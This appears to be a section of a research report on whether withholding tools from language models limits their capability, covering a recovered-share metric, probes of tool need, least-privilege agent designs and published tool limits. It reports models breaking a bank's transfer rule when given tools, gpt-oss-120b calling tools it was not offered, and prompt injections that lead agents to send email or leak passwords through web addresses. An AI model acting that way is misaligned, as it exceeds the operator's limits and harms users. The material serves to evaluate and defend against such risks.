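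Another 11% of the responses in the benchmark broke the required answer format, and 276 of those 1,231 were still correct. The researchers had no record of why each response ended, so they could not tell a model that miscalculated from one that ran out of tokens. Recording the reason would take almost no effort and would distinguish these cases.

### Recovered share

The results of a paired test can be reduced to one number, the recovered share. This is a measure introduced here, not one from the research literature:

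recovered share = (accuracy without tool − baseline) / (accuracy with tool − baseline).

The baseline is the score a model would get without doing the task, such as by guessing. A share of 100% means withholding the tool did not lower the model's score, and 0% means the model did no better than the baseline.

In the circuit task, the chance of guessing correctly is 1/220, or about 0.0045. At depth 127, Sol 5.6 got 3 of 100 right without tools and 50 of 50 with an interpreter, so its recovered share is

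(0.03 − 0.0045) / (1 − 0.0045) = 0.026, or 2.6%.

| Depth | Sol 5.6 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100% | 60% |
| 127 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 255 | 0.6% | −0.5% |

The negative figure is indistinguishable from zero. It arises because Opus got none of 100 right, while guessing would get about one in 220 right. At depth 255, Sol's share is 0.6% whether or not its four failed requests count as wrong answers.

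The figures for depth 15 are much less certain because each condition had only 10 trials. A model with a true accuracy of 75% would get all ten right about 6% of the time. At depth 127, 3 correct answers out of 100 are compatible with a true accuracy of about 0.6% to 8.5%, so the recovered share could be close to zero or as high as 8%. Even so, the fall between the two depths is far too large to be due to chance. These shares apply to two models on one task, and newer models may keep more of the benefit at the same depth.

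A high share can also mean that the task did not require the tool. Kumar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 91.4% on school mathematics without tools and 91.5% with them. With a baseline of zero, the model recovers 99.9% of its accuracy with tools, even though the tools added only 0.1 percentage points. Researchers should therefore report both accuracies alongside the share.

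### Reasoning off as the baseline

The baseline can also be the model's own score with reasoning off. The share then covers only what the written steps add, whereas with chance as the baseline it covers everything the model can do without the tool, including recall and calculation inside its layers.

The exact-output benchmark can illustrate the difference, although it has no condition with an interpreter. Assume that a model with an interpreter would get everything right, and that the chance of guessing an exact output is about zero. Across all four questions, gpt-5.6-sol scored 74.8% with reasoning and 25.2% with it off. With chance as the baseline, its recovered share is 74.8%. With reasoning off as the baseline, it is

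(74.8 − 25.2) / (100 − 25.2) = 66.3%.

The choice of baseline can also make equally capable models look different. Suppose two models both score 75% without a tool and 100% with one, but with reasoning off the first scores 25% and the second 50%. Measured from the reasoning-off baseline, the first recovers 67% of the gap and the second only 50%, because the second could already do more without writing out its reasoning. Chance is the better baseline for deciding whether to withhold a tool, because how the model got its answer doesn't affect the outcome, while reasoning off is better for studying simulation itself.

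It is still imperfect, because gpt-5.6-sol may have reasoned a little even with reasoning nominally off. Written reasoning also includes things other than simulation, such as spotting a formula that makes the loop unnecessary.

### Whether a model knows its simulation is unreliable

A recovered share of 60% is an average over tasks, so it doesn't show whether a particular answer is right. If a model could identify which of its simulated outputs were likely to be wrong, it could warn the user or ask for the tool. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

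In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's internal activity indicates when it needs a tool. Their tasks involve calculations, facts, or procedures to follow step by step, and range from predicting the output of print(2+3) to tracing a program with 20 iterations. The researchers had each of six open models answer without tools, and marked a task as needing the tool if that model failed. They then recorded the model's internal activity at the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from that activity. They used 900 tasks for training and 2,250 others for testing.

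A probe's AUROC is the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen task that needed the tool than to a randomly chosen task that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probes' AUROCs were between 0.89 and 0.96. Part of that success comes from separating very easy tasks from very hard ones, which anyone could do by looking at the size of the numbers in them. On tasks of medium difficulty, which the models solved only some of the time, the AUROCs were still 0.83 to 0.91, so the probes had picked up more than obvious difficulty.

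The models did not use this information well on their own. Asking them to reason about whether they needed a tool made two Llama models worse. Accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, because it wrote that it would call a tool but never made a valid call. When the researchers instead used the probe to choose the opening sentence of each response, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool", the six models made 38% fewer calls on average and lost 1.7 percentage points of accuracy.

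"Already know" somewhat overstates this result, because a probe can find information in a model's activity that the model never uses. The labels also depend on what the models could do when they had to answer directly. A model that can write a long trace might succeed on many of the tasks marked as needing a tool, and a new probe would have to learn which tasks still need one.

A model's stated confidence is less reliable. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence mostly reflects whether the model will stick with its answer, in reasoning models as well as others. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compared stated confidence with a probe on factual questions, across two families of reasoning models and four benchmarks. The probe did better in all 24 comparisons, and its calibration error, the typical gap between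 confidence and accuracy, was 5 to 38 times smaller. The researchers then trained models to state the probe's estimate as their own confidence, so that users would not need the probe.

For a simulated tool, it also matters whether the model is asked for its confidence before or after the simulation. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before reasoning that the model can solve the problem from confidence afterwards that its answer is right. A model might correctly estimate that it can trace a 50-step loop nine times out of ten, yet fail to detect that it made a mistake on step 31 this time. If the model gives an estimate before and after each simulated call, the paired test can check both estimates against whether the simulation matched the hidden real output.

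## Whether removing a tool removes the capability

The recovered share measures how much of a tool's benefit a model keeps without the tool. When a developer withholds a tool to prevent harm, what other people can supply in its place also matters. A chatbot without an interpreter may be unable to finish a long computation, but a user with a laptop can run it in a second.

### The case for removal

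The argument for removing a tool has three premises:

1. The harmful task needs something that the tool supplies.
2. The model cannot supply it alone.
3. Nobody else will supply it.

If all three are true, removing the tool prevents the harm. But they can be true for one combination of task, model and user and false for another, so someone has to check each case.

### Whether the task needs the tool

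Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate what a well-funded attacker could do with it. In biology, most of the improvement came from web browsing and from training the model not to refuse. In cybersecurity, browsing hardly mattered. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program. It did not even try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Taking away the browser would therefore weaken this model in biology and make little difference to its hacking. (The researchers had blocked websites that contained solutions to the exercises, so the 4% leaves out the easiest way a browser could help.)

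Another tool in the same session may provide the same capability. A model without a search engine can still download web pages if it has a terminal with internet access, and a model without an email tool can send a message through a browser that is logged in to the user's account. Removing one tool does little to limit what the model can do unless the harness also blocks these alternatives.

### What the model can supply alone

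OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives scores with and without tools at different levels of reasoning effort. None of the tests is about dangerous knowledge, but they show how much depends on the kind of question. AIME is a mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, HLE is a set of very hard expert questions, and Codeforces scores are ratings in competitive programming. These are the results for gpt-oss-120b:

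| Test | Low effort, no tools | Low effort, tools | High effort, no tools | High effort, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 50.4% | 72.9% | 92.5% | 97.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 67.1% | 68.1% | 80.1% | 80.9% |
| HLE | 5.2% | 9.1% | 14.9% | 19.0% |
| Codeforces | 1595 | 1653 | 2463 | 2622 |

On AIME, tools added 22.5 percentage points at low effort and only 5.4 at high effort. The model did much better with long reasoning and no tools than with short reasoning and tools. Some of that reasoning was probably ordinary mathematics rather than simulated code, but either way, withholding tools achieves little on problems of this length if the model's reasoning length is not limited.

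Models depend more on tools for longer computations. On the Boolean circuit task at depth 127, two leading 2026 models each solved 3 of 100 problems without an interpreter and almost all of them with one. Some scientific computing is far too long for a model to write out. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*, Claude used specialist programs such as RFdiffusion and up to 12,500 hours on Nvidia H100 processors. Programs like RFdiffusion are neural networks whose behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers that the language model has never seen, so simulating one would require information the model lacks as well as an extremely long computation.

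Without browsing, a model can supply only information it learned in training. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b, without browsing, answered 16.8% of the obscure questions in SimpleQA correctly and 78.2% incorrectly. Established knowledge is harder to remove. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss-120b's training data, yet Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, whose training data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. Removing search affects such knowledge even less, because the model keeps everything it has learned.

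For actions outside the session, the premise is true by definition.

### What other people can put back

A user can take over the harness's job by running the programs the model writes and pasting the output into the conversation. The output is real, so the model doesn't need to simulate anything. In the circuit experiments, the models could write working programs, and a user who ran them would restore nearly all of the lost performance. Doing this by hand would be tedious in a session with hundreds of calls, but the user could automate it with a short script.

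Users can restore search in the same way. A user who does not know what to search for can ask the model for a query, type it into a search engine and paste back the results. Users cannot so easily replace a private database or thousands of hours of computing time.

Removing a tool works much better at preventing harm when the user doesn't want the harm. A user who wants to send a threatening message can copy the model's draft into an email. But the harm may instead come from the model's own mistake or from a prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or message the model reads). The user then has no reason to carry out the action, although the model could still persuade them to do it.

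Developers have little control over which tools an open-weight model is given, because anyone can download it. If a developer releases the model without a browser, someone else can still connect one later.

Tests with people can measure how much of the lost capability users restore after a tool is removed. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes human uplift trials, which compare people who have access to a model with people who don't. In a trial from March 2026, novices worked on biosecurity knowledge tasks with either several leading models or ordinary internet search. A trial of tool removal would need another group that used the same models without their tools. If that group did as well as the group with tools, removing the tools would have provided no protection on those tasks.

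### Does simulation make removal pointless?

Removing a tool can reduce a model's capability even if the model can simulate the tool, because the simulated output often isn't accurate enough for the harmful task. The opposite argument, that removal changes nothing because the model can write out whatever the tool would have returned, holds only when the output is that accurate.

The argument is reasonable for short computations. For long ones, a fall from nearly 100% to 3% is a large loss of capability, even though success is still possible. Taking a majority vote over repeated attempts may not help, since Wallace and colleagues found that it brought no improvement on a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge and troubleshooting.

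Simulation also cannot supply recent or private information, or carry out an action outside the session.

Training with tools can improve a model's performance without them, so future models may need their tools less. Even if withholding an interpreter limits one model, it may make little difference to its successor. Developers need to repeat the test for each new model.

The user's ability to run code on a laptop is a stronger objection to withholding an interpreter than the model's ability to simulate one. The laptop gives exact results, and the length of the program hardly matters. Simulation matters more when nobody is helping the model, for example when an agent works unattended and its harness denies it a tool.

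### Least-privilege designs

Least privilege is a long-standing principle in computer security that each part of a system should have only the access its current task requires. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) applies this principle to an agent's list of tools. An agent that is summarising an email doesn't need to send, forward or delete one. If it has tools that can do these things, an attacker can put an instruction to use them in the email, and the model might follow it.

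Their method gives each tool a risk level and sets conditions that must be met before a riskier tool appears. The email-sending tool appears only when the task requires it and the recipient has been confirmed. That confirmation has to come from the user or a trusted check, never from text that an attacker could have written. The tool should also stay hidden if the model only simulates the check and writes "recipient confirmed".

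When there are several ways to complete a task, the software chooses the one with the lowest score:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk.

A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool adds 1 and a high-risk tool adds 4. The operator sets λ, which controls how strongly the software avoids risk. Suppose an agent can finish a task in one high-risk step or three low-risk steps. The one-step route scores 1 + 4λ and the three-step route scores 3, so the software selects the longer route whenever λ is above 0.5. At the default λ of 2, the scores are 9 and 3.

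In Iyer and Babu's tests, this method stopped planted instructions from triggering the high-risk tools they targeted, and agents could still complete tasks that legitimately required those tools. Tests with seven commercially hosted models showed the same pattern. The protection fails if an attacker can forge the confirmation. It also does not stop the model from misusing a tool once it has permission, for example by entering the wrong payment amount.

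The harness must reject calls to hidden tools as well as leave them off the list, because a model can call a tool it has not been offered. gpt-oss-120b did this repeatedly with a file-editing tool.

In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) restrict what an agent's code can do instead of hiding tools. The agent writes programs in a restricted form of the language Scala, and a compiler checks each program before it runs. In one example, an agent has to summarise the changes between confidential contracts. Its code can compare the contracts and pass the differences to a separate model that has no tools. If the code tries to send the text over the internet or put it into the agent's own conversation, the compiler rejects it.

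This design lets the agent compute freely but limits where the results can go. The agent's model never sees the contracts, so it has nothing to reconstruct their contents from. Odersky and colleagues found no significant loss in task performance. The guarantee holds only if the compiler and the approved library are correct and the separate model does not retain what it reads.

### Limits that developers have published

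OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) and *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describe the limits at launch on two products that can browse the web and run code. These limits may have changed since.

| Product | Limit | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Deep research | The Python tool has no internet access | Cybersecurity and other risks from running code online |
| Deep research | The model cannot construct web addresses or visit arbitrary ones | Leaks of private data after a prompt injection |
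| ChatGPT agent | The terminal can only download images, certain datasets and related information | Harm from prompt injections |
| ChatGPT agent | Memory is off | Leaks of remembered data after a prompt injection |
| ChatGPT agent | Some websites are blocked | Use for harmful or illicit activities |

The limit on web addresses is needed because visiting an address can send data as well as fetch it. If an attacker tricks the model into visiting an address with a user's password added to it, the website's owner can read the password.

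Most of these limits restrict the model's contact with the outside world. Both products can still run code and search the web, so OpenAI was not trying to make the models worse at calculation or research. Simulation does little to weaken these limits, because a model cannot leak a password by writing a web request that is never sent.

Developers often limit access to dangerous knowledge by restricting users or tasks instead of tools. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a biology model that OpenAI trained to answer sophisticated questions and to work with specialist tools and databases. Only approved organisations can use it. Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. These controls don't rely on the model being unable to simulate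 a tool. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that some companies have policies that slow public access to agents that use biological AI tools, which is closer to removing a tool.

### Whether models follow rules differently when they have tools

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested whether a model that respects a rule in conversation also respects it when given tools, as a developer might assume. They asked Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, two older open models, to transfer money in a simulated bank that prohibited any single transfer above $1,000.

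Each model received the same requests and rules in three settings. In the first, it had no tools and could only reply in text. In the second, it had a working transfer tool, and the software recorded violations but let them go through. In the third, it had the tool, but the software blocked prohibited transfers. Each model was run 50 times on each of five types of request in each setting, for 1,500 runs in all. None of the requests was a deliberate attack.

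This table shows how often the models attempted or completed a prohibited transfer when they had tools:

| Type of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63% | 0% |
| Ambiguity (the transfer is called an internal adjustment) | 85% | 76% |
| Complexity (the model must do arithmetic first) | 82% | 57% |
| Authority (someone claims administrator powers) | 44% | 26% |
| Utility (the transfer is presented as an emergency) | 12% | 18% |

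In the text-only setting, Llama 3.1 never gave advice that broke the rules. The results show that Mistral did so in 2% of authority requests and 18% of both complexity and utility requests, although the paper's summary describes both models as perfectly compliant in text. On utility requests, Mistral broke the rules equally often with and without tools.

The researchers conclude that access to tools drives unsafe behaviour. The experiment does show that good behaviour in text is weak evidence of good behaviour with tools, at least for these two models. It is less clear that the tool changed the models' willingness to break the rule, because the text-only test counts bad advice while the other two count prohibited transfers. A model without a transfer tool also has an obvious reason to decline a transfer. It would be fairer to ask the text-only model to write the exact transfer request it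 would make, then judge that request by the same rule.

Yu and colleagues also report that Llama attempted violations in 82% of complexity runs but completed them in only 41%. They take the difference as a sign that counting only completed violations hides much of the risk. But 41 is half of 82, and the software blocked violations in half of the runs with tools. If the researchers divided the completed violations by all 100 runs with tools, Llama may have broken the rule equally often in both settings. It still makes sense to record blocked attempts, as they advise, because a block shows that the safeguard worked, not that the model followed the rule.

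### Biology and cybersecurity scores with and without tools

Few published assessments give scores for the same hazardous-domain tasks in both conditions. One of the clearest designs is in Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which compares that model with three other open models. Two of its biology tests ran both ways:

- LitQA2 has 199 questions that usually require a particular scientific paper. With tools, the models could search a collection that contained all the relevant papers.
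- SeqQA has 600 questions about biological sequences of the kind that arise in routine laboratory work. With tools, the models could run Python with several biology libraries.

The models could make up to five tool calls per question. Meta reports that tools "dramatically" improved performance on LitQA2, but it shows the scores in a chart and gives no exact figures in the text. The search tool covered a small collection that contained every answer, so ordinary web search would probably help less.

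Meta's cybersecurity results show why a comparison of a model with and without tools must use the same tasks. Without tools, Code World Model scored 63.6% on multiple-choice questions about hacking, and it solved 25% of 40 capture-the-flag exercises when it had a command line and Python. The second score is lower because carrying out an attack is harder than answering questions about one, not because the tools made the model worse.

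Other assessments have similar gaps. Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b with and without browsing on biology questions but show those results in charts. In one comparison of long answers about biological risks, OpenAI gave its own models browsing but tested Kimi K2, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1 without it, so the differences could come from the models or the tools. SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, scored a pre-release model separately on knowledge questions and on agent tasks that used tools. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) lists combining language models with biological tools among the important capabilities it did not assess.

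A comparison can also change two things at once. According to *Section 6*, an online summary of results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model scored 86.9% on the BrowseComp research questions with search and 24.0% with no tools and no reasoning. We can't tell from these two figures how much of the difference was due to search.

Tools can also inflate a score. OpenAI points out that if a model finds the answer to a test question online, the test no longer measures whether the model could work it out. Blocking websites that contain the answers reduces this problem, but blocking too many also removes information that a real user could find.

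### From fidelity to danger

Even a good measurement of a simulated tool's fidelity leaves out much of what determines danger. An assessment should add four things.

A person who can tell that an output is wrong can discard it and try again. Suppose a task has five steps and the model gets each one right half the time. If the user can check each step before moving on, the task takes 10 step attempts on average. If errors show up only at the end, a complete run succeeds once in 32 tries, and the average rises to 160 step attempts. OpenAI makes a related point in its GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card, which proposes a 50% success rate as the threshold for concern on one protein test. Biological experiments are expensive, and one unreliable step can hold back a whole project.

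A high pass@k score is dangerous only if someone can find the correct answer among the k attempts. A program can check a password almost instantly, but checking a laboratory result may take weeks. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss-120b would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of professional capture-the-flag exercises. A well-funded attacker could make that many attempts in private, for instance when looking for flaws in open-source code, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

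**The cost per correct result.** If a reliable check exists and attempts are independent, the average cost is

(cost of one attempt + cost of checking it) / chance of success.

If an attempt costs $1 to make and $0.10 to check, a correct result costs about $37 at a 3% success rate. If each check costs $1,000, a correct result costs about $33,000. With a tool that always works, the costs would be $1.10 and $1,001. These estimates do not apply when the model makes the same mistake every time, because more attempts will not produce a correct answer.

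A confident wrong answer can waste an attacker's time, but it can also cause an accident or mislead someone who meant no harm. The danger increases when a developer removes only some of an agent's tools. Suppose an agent loses the tool that checks an account balance but keeps the one that makes payments. If it simulates the check, it may make a real payment based on an invented balance, so removing the payment tool would have been safer.

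### Four cases

These criteria lead to different conclusions for different tasks.

| Task | What the model can do alone | Checking the result | What a user can restore | Effect of removing the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply a few small numbers | Usually gets it right | Easy | Everything, with a calculator | Almost none |
| Run thousands of exact steps | Usually fails | Easy for some problems, otherwise requires another run | Nearly everything, if an ordinary computer is enough | Large for an unattended model, small for a user with a computer |
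| Report today's share price | Can only guess | Requires an outside source | Everything, by looking it up | Large for an unattended model, small for a user with internet access |
| Send a message | Can only write the text | Check whether it arrived | The sending, if the user chooses to do it | Prevents the model from sending it, provided no other route is open |

Anyone who can check a model's guess at a share price already has access to the real price, so they don't need the simulated tool. A long computation can be different, because some answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, multiplying the prime factors of a large number together is much easier than finding them.

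### What a test without tools leaves out

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats a system's access to the outside world as a separate risk factor from its capability. A test without tools measures only part of a model's capability and doesn't measure its access. On the circuit task, a tester who withheld the interpreter would have concluded that the model could hardly solve the problem. A model tested without tools may have an interpreter, a search engine, an email account and users who will run its code once a company deploys it.

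Testing a model with only a few basic tools can also underestimate its abilities. Meta gave its models only a command line and Python for the cybersecurity tests, and acknowledges that better tools might have revealed more ability. OpenAI similarly describes its danger assessments as a lower bound, because further training, different prompts or longer sessions could bring out abilities that the tests missed.

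Developers therefore need to test the system they plan to release with its actual tools and limits, and again with tools a user could easily add. If they withhold an interpreter, a tester can act as the user by running the model's programs and pasting back the output. The second test matters more for an open-weight model because the developer cannot control which tools people will connect. A test without tools still shows what the model can do alone, but a low score is not enough to call the deployed system safe.
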